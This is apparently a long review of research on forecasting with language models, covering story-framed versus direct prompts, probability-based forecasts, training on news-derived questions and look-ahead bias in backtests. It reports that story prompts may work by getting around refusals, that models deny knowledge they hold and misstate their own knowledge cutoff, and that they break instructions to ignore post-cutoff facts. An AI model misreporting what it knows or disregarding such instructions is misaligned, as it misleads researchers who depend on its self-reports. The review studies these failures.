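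Much of the difference in the Oscar results arises because GPT-4 often did not name a single winner when asked directly. For Best Actor, it named several people in 26 per cent of its answers and gave no pick in almost half. It named Smith alone 19 times and Denzel Washington alone 7 times, so Smith received 73 per cent of the single picks. For Best Actress, Chastain received about 22 per cent of the single picks. The stories still did better, with 97 per cent for Smith and 42 per cent for Chastain, but these differences are much smaller than those in the table.

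GPT-4 might also have learned the results in training. OpenAI has not published the training data, and a few documents from after the stated cutoff could have been enough. Pham and Cunningham checked for this by asking about the semi-finalists and winner of a college basketball tournament, winning lottery tickets and the most successful films of early 2022. Both models failed with both kinds of prompt, so they were probably not searching the web. But a small amount of later text could well mention the Oscars without mentioning a lottery draw.

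The result for DeBose is the most suspicious because *West Side Story* only reached cinemas in December 2021, so without later data GPT-4 could not have learned from reviews of her performance. It might have reasoned from history, since Rita Moreno won the same award for the same role in the 1961 film. GPT-4 rarely chose *CODA* for Best Picture, which is evidence against later data, because an article listing the winners would normally include that award.

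### Scripts against direct questions

Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested stories on many more outcomes. The 464 yes-or-no questions came from Metaculus, a forecasting website, and dated from the second half of 2024, after the stated cutoffs of all 12 models. Both prompts included the same news summaries, and each model answered every question five times.

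The story prompt was for a film script set the day after the event would have been settled. In it, the forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss what happened and give the probability their models had assigned to it. The prompt included an emphatic statement that these models were never wrong, because without it the characters sometimes lamented a failed prediction. The table gives Brier scores for the median of the five forecasts. Lu collected news for the 334 questions afterwards, with a date-limited search, and for the 130 on the day each question opened.

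| Model | 334 questions, direct | 334 questions, script | 130 questions, direct | 130 questions, script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.135 | 0.199 | 0.138 | 0.154 |
| o3-pro | 0.139 | 0.203 | 0.131 | 0.172 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.154 | 0.184 | 0.158 | 0.169 |
| GPT-4o | 0.188 | 0.194 | 0.177 | 0.213 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.181 | 0.235 | 0.180 | 0.269 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.180 | 0.269 | 0.184 | 0.268 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.192 | 0.187 | 0.193 | 0.190 |
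| Qwen3-32B | 0.207 | 0.218 | 0.215 | 0.179 |

Direct questions produced better forecasts for 11 of the 12 models on the larger set and for 10 on the smaller one. The exceptions were the two Qwen3 models. Some of the differences, including GPT-4o's on the larger set, are within the margin of error, but o3's and DeepSeek-V3's on that set exceed it.

The prompts differed in more than whether they called for a story. Under the direct prompt, the model had to start from how often similar events happen, list arguments on both sides and then settle on a number. Under the story prompt, it had to write a script of under 150 words. Writing before answering can help a model recall what it needs, so the script put models that do not reason first at a disadvantage. But o3 reasons before it writes, and the script made its forecasts much worse too. A fairer test would let the model analyse the question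 at length before writing the scene.

The models Lu tested seldom refused to forecast. The main exceptions were nine questions about China and Taiwan, which the DeepSeek models would not answer. If the stories about the Oscars worked mainly by getting around refusals, stories had little room to improve the forecasts in Lu's test.

Other changes of wording have done little to improve forecasts. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The models had no news articles, so they had to rely on their weights to answer 100 questions about events in December 2024. The control prompt only asked for a probability.

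In the main analysis, none of the other 37 prompts reliably beat the control. Asking how often the event would occur in 100 similar cases lowered the Brier score by 0.014, and starting from the historical frequency lowered it by 0.011. These gains were statistically significant only in a simpler analysis that ignored differences between questions and models. A simulated dialogue raised the score by 0.009, which could be chance. Two prompts clearly made forecasts worse. Telling the model to use Bayesian reasoning raised the score by 0.030, and having it propose several answers, evaluate them and select one raised it by 0.033.

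In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues combined the more promising prompts and added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. One combination had the model look back from a year in the future, first at a world where the event had happened and then at one where it had not. This combination was the closest of their prompts to a story set after the event. It lowered the score by 0.009, again too little to rule out chance.

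Their average scores, between about 0.21 and 0.23, were not much better than the score from answering 50 per cent every time. Better access to stored facts could hardly have helped with some questions, such as whether it would be warmer at Clermont-Ferrand airport on 15 December than a week earlier. The results therefore show that general advice on how to think does little to improve a closed-book forecast. A prompt that brings out particular facts about an election might still improve a forecast of that election.

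### Measuring how surprising an event is

A model assigns a probability to every text, including a report of something that has not happened yet. Researchers usually express this as bits per byte:

bits per byte = −log₂ P(text) / number of bytes in the text

A text to which the model assigns a probability of one half takes one bit to encode, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit. Dividing the number of bits by the text's length in bytes (a byte is about one letter of English) makes it possible to compare texts of different lengths and models that split words into different tokens.

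In *Introducing talkie* (April 2026), Levine, Duvenaud and Radford applied this measure to talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because works up to that date are out of copyright in the United States. To teach the model to converse, they built exercises from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and other old reference works, but they also used current Claude models as a judge and a conversation partner.

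Levine and colleagues scored nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". The average surprise rose after 1930, most sharply for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This would be expected if events become harder to anticipate the further they are from 1930, but later descriptions also contain more words and names that did not exist then. They call the test an early attempt.

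Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, added a comparison with a current model. Their TypewriterLM has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. They took 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines and put each into a fixed template with its year. Surprise began to rise around the cutoffs of the historical models but stayed flat or fell slightly for Llama 3.1 8B, so later events are not harder to describe in general. But Llama has also learned the later vocabulary, so the comparison does not show whether the rise comes from unfamiliar words or unforeseen events.

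Luo and colleagues also tested recall by giving the models descriptions of 1,744 of the events and asking what each event was and when it happened. The base version of talkie correctly explained and dated 2.9 per cent of the events before its cutoff, and the conversational version 34.5 per cent. For TypewriterLM, the figures were 0.9 per cent for the base version and 6.2 per cent for the best conversational version. So the historical models assigned higher probability on average to descriptions of earlier events, even though they could correctly date very few of them. Familiar names and phrases could produce the same pattern in a model that had not stored the events.

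### Turning sentences into a forecast

Surprise at an event that did happen is not yet a forecast. A forecast also needs the probability of a text in which the event did not happen:

forecast = P("X won") / [P("X won") + P("X lost")]

Take the invented mayoral election in Marrow Bay, where Ines Tolland is challenging the incumbent, Piet Oduya. Suppose the prompt is "Marrow Bay voted for a mayor yesterday." and a model trained before the vote gives these probabilities to the next sentence:

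| Next sentence | Probability |
|---|---|
| Ines Tolland won. | 0.0006 |
| Ines Tolland lost. | 0.0002 |
| Piet Oduya won. | 0.0009 |
| Piet Oduya lost. | 0.0001 |

The sentences about Tolland give her a 0.0006 / 0.0008 = 75 per cent chance of winning, and those about Oduya give him a 90 per cent chance, though only one of them can win. The two figures add up to more than 100 per cent because reporters usually name the winner, so "won" follows either name more often than "lost". Counting both ways of reporting each result, so that a Tolland victory includes "Tolland won" and "Oduya lost", gives her 0.0007 / 0.0018, or 39 per cent. Other wordings, such as "Voters re-elected Piet Oduya", would change the figure again, and nobody can list them all.

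Length distorts the forecast too. Suppose the first sentence becomes "Ines Tolland won by 212 votes." and the added margin makes it a thousand times less probable. Comparing it with "Ines Tolland lost." would put her chances of winning at 0.3 per cent, although the extra detail has nothing to do with who wins. Using bits per byte does not solve this. The longer sentence has about 0.69 bits per byte and "Ines Tolland lost." about 0.68, which makes a win and a loss look about equally likely. The sentences have to contain the same amount of detail.

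A harder problem is that newspapers prefer surprising results. Suppose Tolland really has a 20 per cent chance, and that newspapers outside Marrow Bay report nine in ten defeats of an incumbent mayor but only three in ten re-elections. Among the reports a model could learn from, the share with a winning challenger would be

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.43

A model that predicted newspaper text perfectly would therefore give her 43 per cent. To recover the 20 per cent, a forecaster would have to know how often each result makes the news, or estimate a correction from many earlier elections whose results the model had not seen.

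Famous names cause a similar error. Duderstadt and Helm (2026), in *A Model of the Language Process*, trained a model on American texts from 1990 to 2019, each labelled with its year. When they had it fill the gap in "President … made a speech today", its first choice was always Obama, whatever the year. They corrected this with Bayes' rule:

P(name | sentence, year) = P(name | sentence) × P(year | name, sentence) / P(year | sentence)

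They replaced the first factor on the right, which reflects how common a name is overall, with equal probabilities for the four most likely names. The corrected model then matched the presidents to their terms. For an election forecast, though, equal starting probabilities would also discard what the model had learned about the candidates' chances before the campaign.

### Good probabilities and poor answers

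*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can perform differently depending on whether it is scored on the probabilities it assigns or on the answers it writes. The benchmark has 866 questions based on texts published between 1831 and 1930. It uses the same comparison between competing texts, though it does not test forecasting. One version measured whether a model gave the authentic answer a higher probability than several wrong or anachronistic ones. In the other, the model wrote its own answer and other models judged it.

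The table gives scores out of 100 for answering questions about facts and inferences, and for filling in missing text. The two versions use different scales, so the useful comparison is between models within a column.

| Model | Facts, by probability | Facts, written answer | Missing text, by probability | Missing text, written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base | 44.0 | 20.3 | 39.5 | 1.5 |
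| talkie, conversational | 25.1 | 22.6 | 37.4 | 6.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37.0 | 25.5 | 8.6 | 7.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 96.1 | – | 93.0 |

The base version of talkie had the best probability scores but ranked near the bottom when it had to write. Underwood and colleagues could only score open models by probability, so they could not compare talkie with models like GPT-6 Astra on that measure.

Style accounts for part of talkie's lead. Current models wrote many of the wrong answers, and a model trained on the web may assign their prose a higher probability than authentic Victorian prose. This pushed some modern models below chance on the longer answers. A version of talkie with the same design but trained on web text scored 34.1 on facts, 10 points below the original, and 18.2 on missing text, 21 points below. The gap was smaller on facts, where answers are usually shorter and style matters less.

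A model too weak to answer a forecasting question properly might therefore still give useful probabilities. Underwood and colleagues consider none of the models accurate enough yet for research that relies on these probabilities, even research about the past. Forecasting the future would require at least as much accuracy, as well as the corrections for wording and newsworthiness.

### Training on questions from the news

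Another advantage of direct questions is that developers can train a model to answer them better. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes training questions generated from about 248,000 news articles. One model wrote up to three questions per article, and a second rejected flawed questions and removed clues to the answers. More than 40 per cent of the questions the second model initially selected contained the answer. The final set, OpenForesight, has 52,183 questions with short answers, mostly names or places. One question generated by the same procedure is who will become prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025.

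They then used reinforcement learning. For each question, the model gave an answer and a probability q that it was right. One part of the reward was a variation on the Brier score in which higher is better:

1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right, and −q² if it is wrong

If an answer has a true chance p of being right and the model states a probability q, the average reward is 2pq − q². This is highest when q = p, so the model does best by giving its honest probability. But the average reward is then only p², or 0.01 for an answer with a 10 per cent chance. A model trained on this reward alone answered "Unknown" to about 40 per cent of the questions. Chandak and colleagues therefore added one point for every right answer. This raises the average for the 10 per cent guess to 0.11 without changing the best choice of q, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4 per cent. When they rewarded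 only right answers, the model's probabilities became worse than useless.

The resulting model, OpenForecaster8B, started from Qwen3 8B. On 302 questions about events between May and August 2025, its probabilities scored better than those of gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model, although some larger models were correct more often. The same training raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 25 percentage points.

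Llama's result is better evidence of improved forecasting than Qwen3's. Llama's training data ends in December 2023, before any of the training questions were settled, so it could not earn rewards by recalling outcomes. Qwen3 came out in April 2025 without an official cutoff and may have learned some of the outcomes from its training data. Still, part of Llama's gain may come from learning to commit to a short answer. Question training brought the same kind of improvement in tests of recall.

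### Models and expert forecasters

Lu's comparison of o3 with the experts whom Metaculus had paid to answer some of her questions is misleading. She reports a very large lead for the experts, but their score of 0.0225 is a median across questions, while o3's 0.135 is an average. The experts' average was 0.157 on 157 questions, slightly worse than o3's on all 334. On the smaller set, the experts averaged 0.122 on 41 questions and o3-pro averaged 0.131 on 130. These averages do not show who was better, because the experts answered only some of the questions.

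ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, avoids some of these problems by adjusting scores for the difficulty of the questions. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, scored 0.081 and GPT-4.5, the best model at the time, scored 0.101 (lower is better). Several models had overtaken the general public. By extending the trend in a straight line, they projected that models would catch up with superforecasters in November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

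That month has passed, but the projection is not evidence that the models met it. On Metaculus, a team of professional forecasters beat a team of the best bots in all four quarterly comparisons from mid-2024 to mid-2025, and professionals still led the individual models in May 2026. Much stronger models have come out since, so the lead may have narrowed or disappeared.

### When search supplies the facts

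Most serious forecasting systems search for news, which removes one cause of bad forecasts. A model that cannot recall who is standing in Marrow Bay can find the names in an article. Chandak and colleagues found that supplying news improved accuracy by 9 to 18 per cent across models, even though they only used articles published at least a month before the outcome. Supplying more than five short extracts brought little further gain.

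Models still differ in accuracy when they have the same search results. All 12 of Lu's models received the same articles, but their scores with direct questions on the larger set ranged from 0.135 for o3 to 0.274 for GPT-4o mini, which did worse than if it had always answered 50 per cent. The difference must come from what the models had learned and how they used it.

One of Lu's questions shows how knowledge stored in a model's weights may still help it forecast. The question was whether the US Department of Agriculture would close a recall of liquid egg products by 1 October 2024. o3 forecast 80 per cent. Its answer started from a figure of about 85 per cent for similar recalls closing within three months, then adjusted this for the size of the recall and the shelf life of eggs. GPT-4o mini forecast 30 per cent, and its answer included no such figure. The recall did close in time, but o3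 may have made its figure up, since its answer gives no source. A search for news about one recall would be unlikely to return the history of all the others, so a model's forecast could still suffer if it cannot retrieve such a figure from its weights.

Sometimes a model can answer a forecasting question almost entirely from the prompt, with little use of what it learned in training. When ForecastBench included a prediction market's current forecast in the prompt, GPT-4.5 mostly copied it. Its answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the market's, and 26 of 122 were identical. Bastani and colleagues point out that copying works well but reveals little about the model's own ability.

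The gap therefore probably does the most harm in closed-book forecasts and for background facts that nobody thinks to look up. Measuring that harm would require testing the same models on both recall and forecasting, which the studies described here do only in part. Luo and colleagues measured recall and surprise in the same historical models, but not forecasts. Chandak and colleagues found that training a model to forecast also made its confidence more accurate on SimpleQA, a test of recall, but they did not examine whether recalling particular facts led to better forecasts.

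A direct test could start with facts relevant to a set of forecasting questions, such as the result of the previous election in each town. Researchers would pick out those that a model can supply when continuing the original article but not when asked. They would then have it forecast each outcome twice, once from the question alone and once with these facts written into the prompt, and calculate

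cost of the gap = Brier score without the facts − Brier score with the facts

Adding irrelevant facts of the same length to other prompts would show how much of the improvement came from the extra text alone. If the relevant facts helped little more than the irrelevant ones, the model's difficulty would be in judging the evidence, and better recall would not help.

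## Testing forecasts on events the model may remember

The most reliable way to test a forecaster is to collect forecasts and wait for the outcomes. But a question about next year's elections takes a year to score, and by then a newer model may have replaced the one that answered it. Researchers therefore often backtest models on past events, which can cover decades of elections, prices or interest rates. This is especially useful in finance, where a few months of returns rarely show whether a strategy worked through skill or luck.

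A model tested on a past event may already have learned what happened. On 28 July 2020, Kodak announced a government loan of $765 million to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs, and the next day its shares rose by as much as 318 per cent. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, gave Llama 3.3 70B only the company's name, its ticker symbol and the date 29 July 2020, and asked whether the share price had gone up or down. The model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. If the model were shown the loan announcement in a backtest and asked whether the news was good for the shares, a correct answer would be weak evidence of good judgement. Look-ahead bias is the inflated accuracy that results from such knowledge.

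### What a failed question can show

Because of the elicitation gap, a model that fails a question about an event may still have stored the outcome. Asking the model what happened and using only the events it gets wrong is therefore a weak precaution.

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) give a possible example. They asked GPT-4o, whose stated knowledge cutoff was October 2023, when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023. It replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023 and asked again, it gave the correct date, 15 November. In October the press had already discussed a November visit, so the researchers acknowledge that the model may have guessed.

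Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested such denials with dated facts about the American economy, such as the inflation rate for June 2023. One prompt asked the model to choose among several values. Another listed each value twice, once with a claim to know it and once with an admission of guessing. GPT-5 chose the right value 76 per cent of the time but claimed to know only 38 per cent of the facts. When it said it did not know, it was right 61 per cent of the time, compared with about 27 per cent by chance. Qian and colleagues left out figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value.

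This differs slightly from failing a direct question, because the right value was among the options and recognising a value is easier than producing it. But it shows that researchers cannot rely on a model's output about its own knowledge.

Some researchers still rely on direct questions to show that a backtest is sound. In *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (Izadyar, 2026), GPT-4o judged whether undated economic announcements from 1996 to 2024 would strengthen a currency, and a trading strategy based on its judgements performed well. To rule out memory, Izadyar asked GPT-4o to guess the year of each announcement, to state how inflation and unemployment had correlated with currency returns, and to recall which way each currency had moved each month. The model rarely guessed the right year, the correlations it gave varied widely, and the strategy's returns were unrelated to those of a portfolio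 built from the monthly movements it recalled.

Leaving out the dates was a sensible precaution, but these three checks can only detect memories that a direct question brings out. Izadyar's other check doesn't have this weakness. Izadyar compared GPT-4o with GPT-3.5, whose training data ended two years earlier, and found that the difference between their judgements did not change significantly after GPT-3.5's training data ended. Izadyar acknowledges that two years may be too short to detect a small effect.

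So there is good evidence that models store facts they fail to state and that their denials are unreliable. Whether an outcome that a model cannot state still improves its forecast is an inference. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show why even a faint memory would matter if the model used it. They assume that the memory moves the forecast part of the way towards the outcome:

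forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

Here w measures memory's influence on the forecast, from 0 for no influence to 1 for a forecast that simply repeats the outcome. Suppose a model with no memory of an election's result would give the eventual winner a 40 per cent chance, for a Brier score of 0.36. If memory moves the forecast halfway to 100 per cent (w = 0.5), it becomes 70 per cent and the score falls to 0.09, which removes three quarters of the error. A memory too weak for the model to name the winner could therefore distort a backtest considerably.

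### Telling the model to forget

Another common precaution is to tell the model to ignore everything it learned after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this simulated ignorance and compare it with real ignorance in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*. They gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, of which 201 came due before the earliest of the models' knowledge cutoffs and 276 after the latest. They told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. If the instruction worked, the models should have done about equally well on both groups.

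Without the instruction, the models had an average Brier score of about 0.11 on the earlier questions and 0.24 on the later ones. The instruction closed 48 per cent of this gap overall. It closed 91 per cent for questions about business but only 33 per cent for questions about politics and geopolitics, perhaps because the press covers elections and wars heavily.

Having the models reason before answering made little difference once the instruction was in place. Gemini 2.5 Flash openly broke the instruction when asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023. It noted that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had ratified an application and gave a probability of 100 per cent. A check of the written reasoning found no forbidden knowledge in more than 98 per cent of cases, but the models still did better on the earlier questions. The gap was larger for the three models trained to reason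 (0.097) than for the other six (0.067), although the check found forbidden knowledge in their reasoning slightly less often.

The later questions might simply have been harder, so Li and colleagues ran three checks:

- Human forecasters on Metaculus scored 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones, using only forecasts from each question's first two weeks.
- On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204. On questions that came after both cutoffs, GPT-5.1 did slightly better.
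- Each of these two models got abruptly worse at its own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

A model that obeyed the instruction would have to forecast from the start of 2023, little more than a year ahead for the earlier questions and at least two years ahead for the later ones. Some gap could therefore remain even if the instruction worked perfectly. The human scores do not fully settle the matter, because the human forecasters did not have this handicap.

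Zhang and Stadie raise the more general problem that a model also has more background information about events close to its cutoff, which it can legitimately use to forecast them. They scored five leading models on questions that came due at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so the models could not have learned the outcomes. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions. Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes alone cannot separate background knowledge from memory, however many questions there are.

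One way to separate background knowledge from memory of outcomes is to look for a jump at the training cutoff, because background knowledge should fade gradually while memory of outcomes should stop there. The jumps that Li and colleagues found are therefore better evidence of memory than the 52 per cent figure. But when Zhang and Stadie looked for jumps in current models, they found only one, and no significant leakage at the cutoff in five models whose scores had looked suspicious. Look-ahead bias is still possible for older events. Few documents about an event appear in the first few weeks after it, so memory may be weakest for events just before the cutoff.

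A better prompt can make models follow the instruction more often. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the model write one or two short sentences before it answered. One restated its assumed cutoff, and the other recalled relevant facts from before that date, with their years. The table shows how often the models correctly answered multiple-choice questions whose answers depended indirectly on later events.

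| Model | Instruction only | With step-by-step reasoning | With both sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.0% | 32.6% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o | 50.5% | 25.1% | 66.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.6% | 61.2% | 70.2% |

Asai and colleagues suspect that step-by-step reasoning leads the model to recall the facts it should ignore. That would fit the evidence that reasoning helps models recall stored facts, which is useful in a quiz but harmful here.

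They also asked Llama whether each of 900 historical events had occurred, with the assumed cutoff up to nine years before the event. The right answer was always no, and Llama knew the year of every event. The two sentences raised its success rate from 72.0 to 89.5 per cent, although it could have scored 100 per cent by always saying no. More importantly, the experiments measured only whether the model's answers complied with the cutoff. A model can deny that an election has taken place and still give the winner too high a probability. Finding out whether the two sentences reduce look-ahead bias would require a forecasting test like that of Li and colleagues.

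### Pretending it is another year

Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as it would have on a date just before each figure came out, rather than telling it what to ignore. The share of answers that presented the outcome as already known fell from 39 to 1 per cent, but accuracy hardly changed. The instruction made the answers look like predictions but did not prevent the model from using what it had learned about the outcomes.

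*Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) presents a test that does not require the true outcomes. A model was given the latest US interest rate, growth and inflation figures and asked to forecast one of them a year ahead. One prompt gave the real date and the other gave 15 February 2030, with the same figures in both. Both prompts included an instruction to ignore everything the model knew from three years before the real date onward. If the model followed it, the two forecasts should be similar.

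The test covered 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, with 100 forecasts per prompt, using Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1. All three models failed for all three economic variables, and the differences were largest around the financial crisis and the pandemic. In the figures from November 2008, for example, growth was 0.8 per cent and inflation was 3.7 per cent. The models usually described the start of a recession when the prompt gave the real date, but put more emphasis on inflation and made higher forecasts when it gave the date in 2030.

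Failing the test does not prove that the models used the outcomes. A forecaster in November 2008 would also have known that a crisis was under way, and the models' explanations mostly referred to events before the forecast date. The models also failed a second version of the test, which moved the cutoff up to the forecast date, but that failure could have come from either knowledge of the outcome or ordinary knowledge of the period. In one clear case of look-ahead bias, however, a Qwen3 forecast dated August 2008 cited the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

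The date itself might also affect the forecasts. To check, Eliseev and Seleznev varied the fake date up to 2035. The forecasts changed somewhat, and some of Qwen3's growth forecasts depended on the month, but most of these differences were much smaller than those between forecasts with real and fake dates.

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, show how superficial a change of date can be. They compared the year that a model states when asked with the year that its grammar implies. To find the implied year, they gave the model the words "In 1960 there", "In 1961 there" and so on, and compared the probabilities of "was" and "were" with those of "is", "are" and "will". The first year for which the past tense was less probable counts as the model's present.

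They then told a small OLMo 2 model, which they had trained with the current year in its prompt, that it was some other year between 1900 and 2250. The model stated the year it was given 94.6 per cent of the time, but the implied year matched it only 1.7 per cent of the time and always stayed between 2019 and 2030. Larger models did not consistently do better. Two Qwen3.5 models always stated the right year, but the implied year matched it in only 1.1 per cent of cases for the 9-billion-parameter model and 53.3 per cent for the 27-billion-parameter model.

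This experiment is a clear case of a prompt changing a model's answer to a question without changing how the model continues a sentence. It gives us reason to doubt that a model that gives the year as 2005 will also forecast as if it were 2005. The experiment tested verb tense, not knowledge of events, so it does not directly measure look-ahead bias.

### Remembering an outcome and using it

A stored outcome spoils a backtest only if it affects the forecast. The test that Gao and colleagues built around questions like the one about Kodak treats memory and its use separately. It has four steps:

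1. Ask the model whether a company's share price went up or down on a given day, with no news in the prompt. The allowed answers are "up", "down" and "unknown".
2. Read the probability of each answer before the model writes anything. The memory score is P(up) + P(down).
3. In a separate prompt, show the model a headline published before that day's trading result and have it call the news good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the share price. This is the forecast.
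4. Check whether the forecasts predict returns better when the memory score is high.

Behind the last step is a simple model of what a contaminated forecast contains:

forecast = what the news justifies + γ × L × surprise

The surprise is the part of the return that nobody could have predicted from the news. L measures how much of the outcome the model has stored, and Gao and colleagues use the memory score for it. The coefficient γ (gamma) measures how far the model lets stored outcomes into its forecasts. A model with a high L and a γ of zero remembers what happened but doesn't use it. To find out whether γ is above zero, they fit the regression

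return = a × forecast + b × memory score + c × (forecast × memory score)

with adjustments for the company and the date. If c is positive, the forecasts work better where the model remembers more, which suggests that γ is positive too. The test does not reveal how large γ is.

They applied it to Llama 3.3 70B and 91,357 Bloomberg headlines from 2012 to 2023. Each step up in the forecast, such as from neutral to good, went with a next-day return 0.14 percentage points higher when the memory score was zero and 0.30 points higher when it was one. A similar test on forecasts of companies' investment, based on transcripts of calls with investors, gave a weaker result in the same direction. In 2024, after Llama's cutoff, the memory score for share prices never rose above 0.0001.

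However, the memory score measures how readily the model gives a definite answer, not whether that answer is right. The score was at least 0.95 for about 23 per cent of the cases before the cutoff, yet a typical difference in how far Llama leaned towards "up" predicted a difference in returns of only about 3 per cent of their standard deviation. Its answers would have predicted returns much better if it had remembered the direction in all the high-scoring cases, so many of these confident answers must have been wrong. Qian and colleagues likewise found that Llama's accuracy on economic facts fell to chance after mid-2021, although it still claimed to know them until early 2023.

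Big news may also explain the link between memory and better forecasts. The model probably remembers days with big news best, and headlines may be a better guide to the share price on those days. The link was not statistically significant in 2024, but the memory scores varied so little that year that the regression could hardly have detected one. A better check would use memory scores from a newer model trained on text about 2024. If Llama's forecasts for 2024 were also better on the days the newer model remembered, Llama's own memory could not be the reason.

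Overall, Llama's forecasts were more strongly related to returns in 2024 than before the cutoff. Each step up in the forecast went with a return 0.21 points higher before the cutoff and 0.44 points higher in 2024. The periods differ, so this does not rule out look-ahead bias, but the 2024 result shows that the forecasts had value without it.

The elicitation gap limits this test too, because the first step is a direct question. If Llama had stored an outcome but answered "unknown", the memory score would be low and the test would treat the forecast as unaffected by memory. A more sensitive version could ask the model to continue the opening of a news report from the following day. Researchers could then look for bias in cases where the model supplies the outcome in its continuation but not when asked.

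### Asking about events after training

Forecasting tests are safest when they use events that happened after the latest information available to the model. Developers publish cutoff dates to tell users when a model's knowledge becomes unreliable, but Paleka and colleagues warn that these dates don't guarantee the model has no later information. Post-training data and the instructions a company adds to its chatbot's prompt can both be more recent. The researchers recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff or using the model's release date, which is a firm limit as long as the developer doesn't change the weights or the prompt.

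If a developer gives no training cutoff, researchers can estimate it roughly from verb tense. For 13 base models, van Adrichem and colleagues found that the implied year was off by about ten months on average. That is accurate enough to catch a badly wrong date, but not to choose questions from the month after training ended.

A fair comparison of several models needs forecasting questions about events that happened after the latest of their training cutoffs. Every new model therefore makes some existing questions unusable, and the newest models have the fewest usable questions.

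The choice of questions can also give away answers, even if the model has stored nothing about the outcomes. Paleka and colleagues use the example "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?", which someone might have asked in 2021. Suppose a researcher in 2025 includes it in a test made up of old questions with known answers. The queen would have turned 100 in 2026, so nobody could yet know that the answer was yes, and a forecaster who knows the date of the test can work out that it must be no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8 per cent of the questions in one earlier set, and at least 10 per cent in another, allowed this kind of deduction.

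Questions written from news articles have a related problem, because newspapers report what happened more often than what didn't. One question asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would have thought to ask this beforehand. In the set that contained it, even simple classifiers got over 80 per cent of the yes-or-no questions right. Paleka and colleagues recommend using a question only if the researcher could verify every possible answer at the time of the test, which rules out the question about the queen.

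Live forecasting avoids both problems because the researcher has to choose the questions and record the forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes. ForecastBench works this way, and *FinCutBench* (2026) describes DeepFund, which takes a similar approach to financial markets. However, researchers have to wait for the outcomes, and they can't use live forecasting to find out how a model would have handled the 2008 crisis, which is the kind of question that makes backtests attractive.

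### Training only on old text

Researchers can test a forecaster on 2008 without look-ahead bias by training it only on text from before that year. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents 12 models with 1.3 billion parameters each and yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each took about 2,000 hours of computing on Nvidia A100 chips to train. Post-training has to follow the same rule, since a single modern example could reveal later events. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) also restricts the instructions by date. One of its models learned only from text up to 1999, which leaves more than two decades of later events for testing.

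The main weakness of these models is their size. Qian and colleagues found that the small dated models they tested were near chance on economic facts from both before and after their cutoffs. Such a model cannot leak much, but it also has little knowledge to forecast with. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) reports better results from models with up to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens of dated web text. These models come close to Gemma-3-4B and the original LLaMA-7B, whose training text had no date restriction, on tests of common sense and language comprehension. They are still far behind current leading models, so their forecasts for 2008 would be weak evidence of how well a leading model forecasts.

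Dated models can also serve as a control. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* suggests comparing them with ordinary models of similar size and treating the difference in performance as a lower bound on look-ahead bias. But an ordinary model may also do better because it had more or better training data, and the difference would then overstate the bias. Zhang and Stadie instead compare how much each model's scores change between periods, which removes any constant difference in ability. They warn that this method still overstates the bias if the control is too weak to benefit from recent background knowledge.

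Restricting the training data by date is also hard. Talkie, the model trained on text from before 1931, should not be able to describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933. But when asked who was president in 1936, it names Roosevelt and lists several of his laws, though it misdates some of them. Levine and colleagues first noticed the problem in a 7-billion-parameter version. The 13-billion-parameter version can also give some correct details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

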